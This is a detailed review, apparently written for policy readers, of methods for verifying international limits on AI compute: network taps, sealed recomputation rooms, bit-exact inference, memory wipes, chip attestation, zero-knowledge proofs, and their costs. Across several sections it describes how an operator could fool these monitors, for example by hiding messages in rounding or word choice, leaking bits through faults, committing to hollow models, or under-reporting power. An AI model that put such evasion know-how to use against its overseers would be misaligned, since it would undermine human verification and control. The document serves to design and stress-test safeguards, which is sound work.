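This is a big improvement on a developer hashing its own logs, which could be false, because the inspecting party's own tap hashes the real traffic. The operator can still lie about what the traffic was, for example by passing off data from a secret training run as answers to customers. But the declared model would not produce that data when the computers in the sealed room reran it.

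An operator that can't supply traffic matching a hash fails the check. If the traffic matches but the recomputed answer doesn't, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, so the parties have to investigate. If the parties' computers give different results, they also investigate, and no verdict leaves the room.

A harder problem is that much of the traffic in a data center has nothing to do with AI models. Engineers log in remotely, servers load files and other programs manage the machines. Ideally, inspectors could recompute all outgoing traffic from the incoming traffic, because a cheater would hide messages in whatever they can't explain. Cankaya asks how close operators could get to this ideal and leaves the question open.

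### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits. This change would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya's proposal therefore lets each side use its own chips and gives the other side a way to check what those chips send.

| Part | Who controls it | What the other side fears | Safeguard |
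|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Inspecting party | It sends out secrets. | The operator gets a copy of everything it sends and recalculates the hashes. |
| Relay for outgoing messages | Operator | It changes the messages. | A splitter returns a copy of the relayed message to the inspecting party's device. |
| Small control computers in the sealed room | Each side has its own | They give a false verdict. | A verdict leaves only if all of them agree. |
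| Fast AI chips that repeat the computation | Either side | They return the expected answer without doing the work. | They never see the expected answer. |
| Splitters and one-way links | Both sides inspect them | They contain hidden electronics. | Inspectors can examine them under a microscope or take them to a laboratory. |

A tap could send correct hashes and still leak secrets by slightly changing the hashes' timing or the light that carries them. To prevent this, the relay converts the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes in batches.

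Cankaya recommends putting at least three groups of computers in the sealed room, including one that a third party trusts. The groups protect the parties only if they don't all have the same flaw. That may be hard to ensure for AI chips, since TSMC makes most of the advanced ones. Keeping the expected answer from the fast chips helps, because a sabotaged chip can't fake a match without it.

The sealed room is the operator's greatest risk, because the inspecting party's computers handle weights and customers' data there. Even a few leaked bits could matter. A computer could send one bit by deliberately causing a fault, so the parties would limit how many faults they accept. It could send about ten bits by choosing which of 1,000 daily checks to spoil, unless the room reported the results together. The room might need only three server racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a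 whole data center.

In the main halls, the operator could try to smuggle data past the taps by radio, sound or power lines. Cankaya would use shielding and jamming to keep these leaks below a few kilobits a second, since stopping them completely is unrealistic. At one kilobit a second, moving a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but someone could still hold one secret conversation with a model at roughly 20 words a second.

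### Getting the same answer twice

The check on the doctor's summary works only if the model writes the same summary again, and models often don't. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers, even though it was set to always choose the most probable next word.

Rounding causes these differences. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, so adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order depends partly on its batch size, which is the number of requests it is handling at once. A tiny difference in a sum can change one word of the model's output, which can change all the words that follow.

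A cheater could exploit this by hiding messages in the choice of words, or by blaming rounding for a mismatch that had another cause.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that the order of addition is predictable. Standard software on Nvidia chips gave results identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the weights, the division of work among chips, the software and the batch size stayed the same. Only the batch size changes while a model is running, so the operator has to record one extra number at each step. The exceptions were a few programs for handling compressed weights, in which parallel sums update the same number in an order that can vary.

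Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors. In tests on Qwen3-4B, a small model, the program correctly predicted every intermediate number, including all 71 million compared in one part of the model. An inspecting party could therefore check a rival's Nvidia chips without owning any.

The amount of computing needed seems manageable. Cankaya considers checking 3,200 requests a day, each 6,000 tokens long, on a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. If the operator misreports 0.1% of its records, the check has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. It would keep about 30 server processors busy, assuming that imitating the chips makes the work ten times slower. If requests averaged 100,000 tokens, it would need about 460 processors.

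Exact matching can also expose hidden work. If an operator slips an undeclared request into a batch, the larger batch usually changes the rounding in the declared answers. But batch size made no difference when a model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek designed the software for its V4 models to give the same results at any batch size. This makes recomputation easier but removes the trace of the hidden request, so an agreement might have to forbid such software.

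These tests covered only Nvidia chips. The imitation program also can't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most frontier models. But on real chips, nearly all the mixture-of-experts models Cankaya tested repeated their results exactly.

A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition would be very hard in practice, because every program in the data center would have to cooperate and any update could break it. The commenter also expected that honest users would bear the same burden as cheaters and would move their serious work to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that standard inference software already repeats its results under fixed conditions, and that developers want this because it makes training more stable. The commenter then conceded this for inference.

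Cankaya's test results support that concession. The larger slowdowns come from software that gives the same results at every batch size. One version from the company Thinking Machines reduced how much work the chips could do by about 20%, although DeepSeek reports hardly any loss. An operator can avoid this slowdown by recording its batch sizes, but it would still have to keep old versions of its software for as long as inspectors might ask about them.

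Another solution is to use only whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (November 2026) uses this approach to get identical results on different machines. So far it has shown only that machines agree when their operators are honest, and it doesn't offer a full procedure for catching an operator who cheats.

### When the results only nearly match

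Karvonen and colleagues developed a statistical test for cases where inspectors lack some of the details they need for an exact match. A model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. If the operator and the inspectors start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers, so they should pick the same token unless the top totals are so close that rounding changes which is highest.

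When they pick different tokens, the test measures how close the contest was:

difference = (s_v + T × g_v) − (s_c + T × g_c)

Here s is the model's score for a token, g is the shared random number, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the randomness counts. v marks the token the inspecting party gets, and c marks the one the operator reported. If the two totals are 5.31 and 5.30, the difference is 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If they are 5.31 and 3.10, the operator probably ran something else. The inspecting party averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the averages from honest operators' machines.

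More than 98% of tokens matched exactly. One test case was a provider that saves money by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which the method distinguished from honest work almost perfectly after 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's cached calculations for earlier text less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. The operator does no extra work, and inspectors can process finished text three to five times as fast as a model writes it.

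The test was weaker when the honest runs came from different types of chip. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, although it detected the same change within a few thousand tokens when both sides used the same chips and software.

A second version of the test compares compressed records of the model's internal activity, and can detect 4-bit weights from just two tokens. But it shows only that the declared model processed the text, so an operator could write a secret message, run it through the model and pass the test. It is therefore good for catching a provider that uses a cheaper model, but much less useful against a state that wants to smuggle out information.

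Small mismatches matter more between rivals than between a company and its customers. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that substantially slowing secret training would require either wiping memory every few minutes or recomputing outputs with less than 0.01% left unexplained. Current prototypes leave about 1% unexplained. The paper's author later became more hopeful about developing such measures.

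### Training is harder to repeat

Each step of training changes the model's weights, so inspectors can't repeat a step unless they have the run's exact state just before it. The commenter who conceded the point about inference argued that this rules out cheap spot checks. Cankaya said verifying training is a different problem, and would start by verifying inference and auditing finished models until better methods are ready.

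Two projects published since then suggest that the commenter was too pessimistic. *OPEN-1B* (September 2026) describes a model whose whole training run anyone can repeat bit for bit on Nvidia, Apple or ordinary processors. Its developers released a saved state for every 100 steps, so a checker can repeat any step by starting from the nearest one. However, the main calculations ran several times slower than with standard software. *ReplayAudit* (November 2026) uses sealed records to repeat selected parts of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. Its exact matches came from tests that used the same hardware and software both times.

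Spot checks on a frontier model would still be slow. Suppose one step takes 10 seconds on 32,000 chips. A sealed room with 32 similar chips would need almost three hours to repeat it, and nearly 12 days to repeat 100 steps, even if the model fitted in the room's memory. The operator could save the model's state more often to shorten each check, but each saved state would take up terabytes.

Network taps are also harder to use during training than during inference. During inference, the requests and answers that cross the boundary of a group of chips are mostly text. In training, the groups constantly exchange updates to the weights, so inspectors would have to treat the whole cluster as one unit or record a random sample of the traffic inside it. In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed as an open problem how to use the traffic between chips to show that a cluster had run only the declared work.

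If a run is spread over several data centers, these updates travel between sites, and a secret site could receive a copy. One commenter suggested requiring every hash that leaves one monitored site to match a hash that arrives at another. Cankaya would sample the fibers between sites in a way the operator can't predict, but expects huge new data centers to make multi-site runs unnecessary. That may be true for companies looking for the cheapest way to train, but a state that wanted to make inspection difficult could spread its training out anyway.

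### Showing that nothing else is in memory

Taps and recomputation check what leaves a group of chips, but a secret program could store its results in memory until it could send them. Inspectors can limit this by making the operator fill the memory with random-looking data, which erases everything else.

*Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, describes a test of one way to verify that a server's memory has been wiped. The inspector sends a seed, from which the server calculates enough numbers to fill its memory. The inspector then asks for the numbers at random locations and allows very little time for each answer. The operator must fill all the memory at once, or it could move its secret data from one disk to another.

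An operator might try to keep its secret data and recalculate the missing numbers when asked. To prevent this, each number depends on many earlier ones, so that recalculating one takes too long. The processor in Amodo's tests could do about 40,900 hash calculations in the one millisecond allowed, but recreating a missing number took at least 65,536. Amodo corrected its first published results because they left out part of this requirement.

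From tests on a server with Nvidia H200 chips, Amodo estimates that filling the working memory of a newer GB200 server would take 43 minutes. Doing this once a day would use 3% of the server's time, but it could not be done every few minutes at this speed.

Disks are much slower. Amodo's test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second but averaged about 170 while filling up. At that rate, filling the 15 terabytes of disks in a GB200 server would take about 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once or moving the disks out of the servers might help.

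Some memory can't be overwritten because it holds the program that does the filling. Amodo thinks it can keep this below 1 gigabyte per server. That is too little for a large model, but a cluster of 32,000 chips with four to a server could retain up to 8 terabytes. To use this space for a secret model, an operator would have to split the model among thousands of servers and reassemble it after each wipe. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo hasn't yet worked out how to wipe it.

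Inspectors can also compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. If recomputation shows that the work needed only 80% of the chips' capacity, the operator has to explain the other 20%. Power meters can help with the estimate. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, power measurements are noisy and coarse, which also means they reveal less about a company's work.

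### Judging what the work was for

The sealed room can show that an approved model wrote an answer, but AI screening models must check whether the agreement allows that use. Commenters on Cankaya's draft worried about these models' false alarms. One commenter added that a procedure for investigating alarms can't solve that problem, because the screening software determines how often alarms occur.

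Part of Cankaya's answer is that inspectors could rescreen old records with better software, so a cheater would have to evade programs that don't exist yet. This should deter some cheating, but the operator would have to keep customers' conversations for longer, which creates another secret to protect. Rescreening also doesn't reduce false alarms by itself. Anthropic already uses a system called Clio to look for coordinated misuse of Claude, and deliberately doesn't let its results trigger automatic penalties. An agreement could likewise treat a flag from the screening model as a reason to ask questions, but a rival that received too many would soon stop taking them seriously.

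### What engineers have built

No one has yet built the whole system. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is working on a pilot that combines network taps with the statistical test on a rack of H200 chips. The announcement, published after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, gives no error rates.

A second project focuses on attacking such systems. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month trial at a government-funded research institute, on two servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. The equipment is meant to verify where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model is loaded. Unlike Cankaya's design, it relies partly on security features inside the chips. The institute's experts will try to defeat it with methods including false power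 readings, faked software certificates and physical tampering. Lucid can't see their plan in advance, and the results will be published even if they are bad.

One of Lucid's targets is to estimate the chips' work from their power use to within 10%. In a data center of 50,000 chips, readings that were all 10% too low would hide the work of 5,000 chips. Lucid says that its trial is not good enough for a treaty, and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. The hardest part would be installing so many devices and making sure each is connected correctly.

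Lucid also reports Amodo's assessment that the methods for recomputing AI work have improved a lot, but that the security of the computers that would do it, the installation of taps and the physical protection of the sites are all "not on track". Attack tests on recomputation had not started. Checking which model is running is probably the best prospect for early use, and participants at the May workshop considered it feasible with current methods. Companies have their own reason to want this check, since it would reveal whether an insider had tampered with a model. Anthropic has promised to build a prototype.

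## Can secure chips or cryptographic proofs replace inspectors?

The taps and the sealed room in Cankaya's design need people to install and guard them. Two other approaches might need less human access. In one, AI chips could produce signed reports of their own work. In the other, the operator could prove mathematically that it did a computation correctly, and the inspecting party could check the proof without visiting the site.

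### How a chip signs a report

Many recent chips can already sign a statement about the software they are running. Engineers call this attestation, and it works as follows:

1. The chip's maker stores a secret key inside the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, a small built-in program hashes the rest of the software before running it.
3. The inspecting party sends the chip a random number.
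4. The chip signs the hash and the random number with its secret key. The random number prevents the operator from sending an old report again.
5. The inspecting party checks the signature with the public key, and looks for the hash on a list of approved software.

Companies already use attestation, a check that a server is trustworthy, to protect data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes tools that make encrypted data readable only on servers that pass such a check. Chips lose little speed when protected in this way. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites tests on an Nvidia H100 chip in which the protected mode reduced output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one.

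Attestation shows only which software a chip loaded. To verify a limit on training, that software would also have to record what the chip did next. Baker and colleagues propose that chips log their activity for confidential analysis, which they think could eventually leave a smaller margin of error than any of their other approaches. Before that, engineers would need a way to find the model and the data in a chip's memory even when the operator has disguised them. They would also need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design.

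### Old chips and attached devices

Chip makers would then have to build the new features into their products. The most optimistic estimate the UN Scientific Advisory Board reported was two years to reach production at scale. If every chip made after that had the features, and the world's total AI computing power doubled every year, older chips would provide half of the total after one year and an eighth after three.

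The older chips would still exist, though. Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million of them, more than 600 times the 32,000 needed for a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Owners would have to scrap them or let inspectors monitor them another way.

Attached devices would avoid the wait, since engineers could add them to existing chips. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds, network taps and analog sensors such as power meters. To check declared work with the sensors, engineers would repeat part of it on a small secured cluster, calculate how much power all of it should have taken, and compare that figure with the meters' readings.

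An operator could cheat by doing its declared work more efficiently than the inspectors thought possible. If work that seems to need 10 megawatts really needs 8, the other 2 can power a secret project without causing a discrepancy on the meters. Baker and colleagues therefore list estimating the best achievable efficiency as an open problem, along with detecting code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. The strongest network taps would also need new hardware next to the chip, which would bring back some of the delay.

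### Why a rival would doubt the signature

A signed report can be trusted only if the chip and the key that produced it can be trusted. A factory could keep copies of the secret keys or change a chip's circuits. A commenter on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* thought that analyzing a chip's random numbers would reveal one known kind of sabotage, in which the silicon is altered in a way that even an electron microscope can hardly detect. This may be true, but a state that relies on the chip also has to worry about unpublished kinds of sabotage.

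The chip's owner could also extract the key, and location checks have the same weakness. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, attestation on the H100 doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. That exclusion is reasonable when a customer rents chips from a reputable company, but under a treaty the chip's owner is the suspect. The owner could practise for months on its own copies of the chip before attacking one that inspectors monitor.

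Seals and tamper-resistant packaging help, but Cankaya writes in a draft that complete protection against a capable state is unlikely in the near future, if ever, and therefore assumes that cameras, sensors or guards from diverse backgrounds will watch the equipment. The need for this monitoring removes much of the appeal of a chip that reports on itself.

The chip's maker is a third weakness. Nvidia certifies the keys in its chips, and the US government might secretly order it to certify a false one, so Chinese officials would have little reason to believe reports from Nvidia chips in American data centers. Americans would have the same doubts about Huawei chips in China. If American companies had to use Chinese chips, China might believe the reports, but the companies would be running their most valuable models on a rival's hardware. Both sides would have to trust the same chip, because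 it would have to protect the operator's secrets and produce the other side's evidence.

Three decades of nuclear research have not produced a complex chip that rivals can both trust. A review quoted in Cankaya's draft found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Some warhead measurements need only one fixed calculation, so very simple chips that both sides can trust were enough for them. An AI chip such as the H100 is far more complex, with about 80 billion transistors, and it runs whatever program its owner loads.

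A more promising idea is to let a small device check a large one. In a system called TrustGuard, a simple checker repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and releases a result only if it is correct. The prototype checker took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for engineers to prove mathematically that the design is correct. Such a checker would be far too slow for AI if it had to repeat all the arithmetic, but cryptographic proofs remove that need.

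### What a zero-knowledge proof establishes

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. An operator that has given the inspecting party a hash of its model's weights can later prove that it knows weights that match the hash and turn a given prompt into a given answer. The weights and intermediate results stay secret. The prompt and answer can stay secret too if the statement refers to their hashes instead. Most proof systems still reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, because the architecture determines which calculation the operator has to prove.

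The inspecting party can check the calculation without repeating it. Running a model consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the operator says that multiplying A by B gives C. The inspecting party picks a list of random numbers, r, and tests whether

A(Br) = Cr

If even one number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ, as long as the random numbers come from a large enough range. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, repeating the multiplication the ordinary way takes about 69 billion small multiplications, while the test takes about 50 million.

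Proof systems use related tests that work even when the inspecting party can't see the matrices. The operator commits to every number in the calculation before learning the tests' random numbers, so it can't adjust a false result to pass. Most of the computation needed for a proof goes into making these commitments and answering the tests.

### How fast are the proofs?

In 2024, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for zkLLM to prove the work of a 7-billion-parameter model, but only 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

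Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic released one, FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presented another system the same month and compared it with FlashProve. The speeds in the table come from different chips.

| System | Model | Tokens proved per second on one chip | Proving time compared with running the model | Hides the weights? |
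|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | – | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion weights | 44 | 41–50 times | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 401 billion weights, 16 billion in use per token | 111 | 70–95 times | Yes |

FlashProve also proves less than Sable (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). By default, each FlashProve proof covers a 1,024-token passage and shows only that the next token is the model's first choice. A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including any random choices made in generating it.

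Other developers save time by proving less of the calculation or revealing more about the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to a whole calculation but proves only a few randomly chosen parts. Song reports that it proved five of the 163 parts of a 70-billion-parameter model's calculation in 1,259 seconds. Its developers don't claim that such a small sample authenticates the whole calculation, or that the proofs are zero-knowledge. The system in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a calculation in 6 milliseconds, but every proof contains some of the model's weights.

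### Auditing a fleet of 200,000 chips

Proving all of a data center's work would still take at least 40 times as much computing as the work itself, so the inspecting party has to sample. In a draft, Cankaya calculates how many proofs zkLLM could produce for an example fleet of 200,000 chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip could make about 108 proofs a day and 100 chips nearly 11,000. The inspecting party picks requests at random from the hashes it has already received, and the operator has to prove that an approved model produced the answers.

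As in the calculation for other random checks, if no proof fails in a day, a verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.028% of requests are violations. If violating requests take as much work as others, that share would occupy about 56 of the 200,000 chips. The chance of detecting a violation of that size within two days would be 99.75%.

The audit is much weaker if the violating requests are unusually long. Suppose the attacker in the earlier example uses an unapproved 450-billion-parameter model for 1,000 attempts to enter a network, each a million tokens long. The attempts would take about as much computing as 26 chips do in a day, but they would be only 1,000 of 17 billion requests, so the audit would have a 0.06% chance of picking one of them. If the inspecting party sampled equal amounts of computing instead of whole requests, the chance would be about 75%. Song's system weights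 its samples by computing in this way, but only within a single response.

Sable could make the same number of proofs with 12 chips, for requests twice as long and a model more than twice as large. At Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof, the proofs would cost about $690 a day. FlashProve could make as many proofs with two chips, but for shorter passages.

Auditing larger models would take more chips. In a draft, Cankaya expects proofs for a model 100 times as large to take ten times as long, so the zkLLM audit would use 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the fleet. This is an extrapolation from tests on models with at most 13 billion weights. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the audit would use 10,000 chips, or 5% of the fleet.

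The number of proofs also affects secrecy. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 Sable proofs would reveal a model's weights, and this audit would reach that number in less than two days. Sable therefore suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but its commitment to them can be used for at most 688,127 batches of proofs. Even if every proof were a separate batch, the operator would not need a new commitment for about two months.

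### What a clean audit can miss

The 56-chip limit applies only to work that the operator recorded. Song states that FlashProve-Next proves that a provider holds a valid record of a calculation, but not which chip performed it. Song argues that this hardly matters, because producing the record later costs at least as much as doing the work honestly. That argument holds for a company that wants to save money, but a state might be willing to pay twice. It could answer customers' requests on hidden chips and use the declared ones for a secret training run. Inspectors would still need network taps to connect the proofs to the declared chips.

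Cryptographic proofs can help an operator hide spare computing capacity. Song describes an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which the operator commits to a huge model whose weights are mostly zeros or follow a pattern that makes the calculation easy. The proofs are valid, but the model needs far less computing than a normal model of its size. The operator could then claim that its chips were busy running this model while using them for something else. A proof that keeps the weights hidden is therefore poor evidence of how much computing took place, unless the operator also proves that the weights allow no such shortcut.

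Rounding causes a different problem, because proof systems calculate with whole numbers while AI chips normally use rounded decimals. Sable and FlashProve avoid the mismatch by converting the model to whole numbers. The operator has to serve the converted model to its customers, because a proof about that model doesn't verify answers from the original. In Solberg's main test, 13.7% of the converted model's first-choice tokens differed from the original's, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 83.2% to 81.8%. Many customers wouldn't notice such a small loss, but a company competing for the best score might object.

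Song keeps the original model and accepts small rounding errors, which makes the proof less strict. With the standard settings, an operator could skip or falsify just under half of the computing in each response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would take 6.6 times as much proving work. A prototype took 450 seconds to prove a response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Ideally, the proof would reproduce a chip's exact rounding, but Cankaya's draft lists this as an open problem.

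Training is much further from being provable at scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports taking 131 seconds to prove the calculations it covers for 512 tokens with a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, one prover would need more than 200,000 years to cover the 27 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a large training run, so inspectors would have to sample here too.

Some researchers would therefore start with an agreement under which monitored chips may only run approved models. This could support a pause in training, but it would give governments no way to verify a limit that lets some training continue. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, Lui (2026) warns against relying mainly on this approach. The warning seems right, because governments may want to slow training without stopping it.

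Cryptographic proofs don't remove the need for screening models that classify uses as permitted or prohibited under the agreement. An operator could prove that it had run such a model honestly, but the model's classification could still be wrong.

### How the methods compare with inspection

| Method | Maturity in December 2026 | What the parties have to trust | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
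| Chips that sign reports | In commercial use to protect data, but not secure enough for rival states | The chip's maker, its factory and the governments that can put pressure on them | Anything on the chip, if it has a back door |
| Attached devices | Early prototypes | The devices, and the people who install and guard them | Network traffic, or clues from power use |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Working prototypes for inference, early experiments for training | The mathematics and the software that checks the proofs | Usually the model's architecture |
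| Recomputation in a sealed room | Parts tested, but no complete system | Each side's own computers, and the guards | Weights and customers' data, if the other side's computers have a hidden way out |
| Human inspectors | Decades of use for physical weapons | The inspectors' skill and honesty | Whatever they see and remember |

Cryptographic proofs are the better substitute for the sealed room. The inspecting party's computers would never handle the operator's weights or customers' data, which would remove the operator's greatest risk. Each side could also write its own program to check the proofs, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. A bug in the software that makes the proofs could still cause one to reveal more than it should. FlashProve's developers proved the security of its method with Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, but they have only tested the code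 that runs it.

Cankaya's draft treats proofs as "plan B", to replace the sealed room if the proofs mature. The results of November 2026 are a good reason to develop both plans at once for checking that an approved model wrote an answer. Under either plan, people would still have to install the taps, guard the cables and make sure that no chips are missing.

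## What would it cost, and who would bear it?

Someone has to pay to develop and install a verification system for AI, and to run it every year. The inspected party also loses some time and computing performance, and its secrets may be exposed.

| Cost | What it includes | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Network taps, sealed rooms, and the research to make them secure | Targets and guesses, since no one has built a complete system |
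| Running | Inspectors, guards, travel and repeated computations | Official budgets for nuclear and chemical inspections, rough estimates for AI |
| Lost performance and delay | Slower chips, time spent wiping memory, late projects | Measurements from a few servers, guesses for whole data centers |
| Leaked secrets | Model weights, research plans, military information | Guesses |

Leaked secrets have no agreed price, even in nuclear arms control. Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, cites the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which had seen no analysis comparing what the United States learned from inspections with what it gave away. Krass doubted that one existed. For an AI model, the cost of training at least gives a starting point for an estimate. A rival that stole the weights from a run of 10^26 operations would save about $140 million in compute.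 If inspections added a 1% chance of such a theft each year, the rival's expected saving would be $1.4 million a year. But a government may value its lead in AI far more than the compute behind it, and nobody has a good estimate of how much inspections would raise the chance of theft.

### What inspections cost today

Official budgets give a much firmer idea of running costs. The table draws on the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) and on a budget decision by the OPCW (2025), which verifies the ban on chemical weapons. The last row comes from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2020 President's Budget* (2019). The New START figure comes from Spring and Dodge's *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation* (2011). For the network that detects nuclear tests, the table uses a forecast that Krass reported in 1996, before the network existed.

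| Inspections | Year | Cost | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA nuclear verification | 2026 | €171.4 million | Checks on nuclear material in about 190 states |
| OPCW verification | 2026 | €33.2 million, out of a total budget of €82.9 million | 210 inspections of chemical plants, and other verification work |
| Test-ban network | 1996 forecast | $100 million to set up, then $60–80 million a year | Sensors around the world for tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles |
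| New START, US teams only | 2012 | Over $8 million | Inspections in Russia, and escorts for Russian inspectors |
| All US arms control inspections | 2020 | $71.1 million | Inspectors, escorts, training and equipment for all treaties together |

In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. New START was much smaller. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, each side could make at most 18 inspections a year, so American teams took part in up to 36 a year, at an average cost of about $220,000 each.

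These sums are small compared with spending on AI. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The IAEA's yearly verification budget, roughly $200 million, would cover less than two days of that.

An extra inspection can also cost much less than the average. The OPCW's 2026 verification budget works out at about €158,000 per chemical plant inspection. In 2027 the organization plans 31 more inspections, but the budget rises by only €1 million, or about €31,000 for each extra inspection. Most of the budget probably pays for staff and equipment that the OPCW needs however many plants it visits. The Indian delegation argued in *Administrative and Financial Matters* that the organization could have afforded the higher number of inspections in 2026 as well.

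Inspections have usually cost less than officials expected. Under the INF Treaty, American monitors were stationed permanently at a Soviet missile plant, and Soviet monitors at an American one. Forecasters expected this to cost the United States $30–50 million a year, but Krass cites a later estimate of $12.4 million. New engineering has a worse record of staying within estimates. The estimated cost of destroying America's chemical weapons rose from $1.7 billion in 1985 to more than $10 billion by 1994, because of technical problems and concerns about safety and the environment. Fitting taps and sealed rooms into working data centers is also new engineering, so early estimates of its cost deserve less trust than estimates of inspectors' salaries and travel.

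The inspectorates' budgets also leave out most of what hosts spend. Krass writes that hosting an inspection generally costs more than conducting one, because the host has to hide its legitimate secrets from visitors it assumes to be trained intelligence officers.

### A retrofit for one data center

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets a target that verification equipment added to existing data centers should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These limits are Cankaya's judgment of what governments and companies would probably accept, not an estimate of what the equipment would cost.

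Suppose a data center has 50,000 AI chips, and each costs $40,000 including its share of the servers and cables. The hardware then costs $2 billion. The $40,000 is an assumed round number, and real prices vary with the chip and the buyer.

| Limit | Whole data center | Per chip | Per group of 250 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $200 million | $4,000 | $1 million |
| 1% | $20 million | $400 | $100,000 |

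At the 10% limit, equipping this one data center could cost as much as the IAEA spends on verification worldwide in a year. At 1%, it would cost about half of the OPCW's yearly verification budget. The equipment would last several years, but the world has many data centers. At the same price per chip, retrofitting all 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI has counted would cost about $8 billion at 1% and $81 billion at 10%.

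The 1% limit looks hard to meet. If the sealed room needed three racks with 72 chips each, the chips alone would cost nearly $9 million. That would leave about $11 million for everything else, or some $57,000 for the taps on each group of 250 chips. Nobody can say with much confidence whether that is enough until someone installs taps throughout a large data center.

Guards could cost more than the verification equipment. Permanent monitoring under the INF Treaty cost the United States about $6.2 million per site each year in 1989 dollars, or roughly $16 million today. At that rate, monitoring one site for five years would cost $80 million, or 4% of the cost of the hardware in the example. If a site with 400,000 chips needed no more guards, the share would fall to 0.5%. A few huge data centers would then be much cheaper to verify than many small ones.

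Some plans need more than a retrofit. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect certain agreements to require "major investments" in verification infrastructure. One of their schemes needs special hardware in every monitored data center and a separate data center that both sides have verified. Baker and colleagues warn that the parties might have to replace insecure chips. The example data center could then cost the full $2 billion instead of a tenth of it.

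Lost performance could also cost more than the retrofit. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the 50,000 chips provide $876 million worth of computing a year. Wiping their memory once a day, which Amodo Design estimated would take 3% of a server's time, would waste $26 million a year. That is more than the whole retrofit would cost at the 1% limit. Software that gave repeatable answers but slowed the chips by 20% would waste $175 million a year. If installing the equipment delayed the data center's opening by a month, the owner would lose another $73 million worth of computing.

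### Are these costs negligible?

US experience mostly supports Coe and Vaynman's assumption that monitoring budgets are negligible compared with the cost of an arms race. Krass put the cost of all US arms control agreements in the mid-1990s at about $1 billion a year, including generous aid to the former Soviet republics, when the military budget was $260 billion. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) forecast that five agreements would cost up to $3 billion initially and $0.7 billion a year after that, but would eventually save at least $9 billion a year. In the first year or so, they might cost more than they saved.

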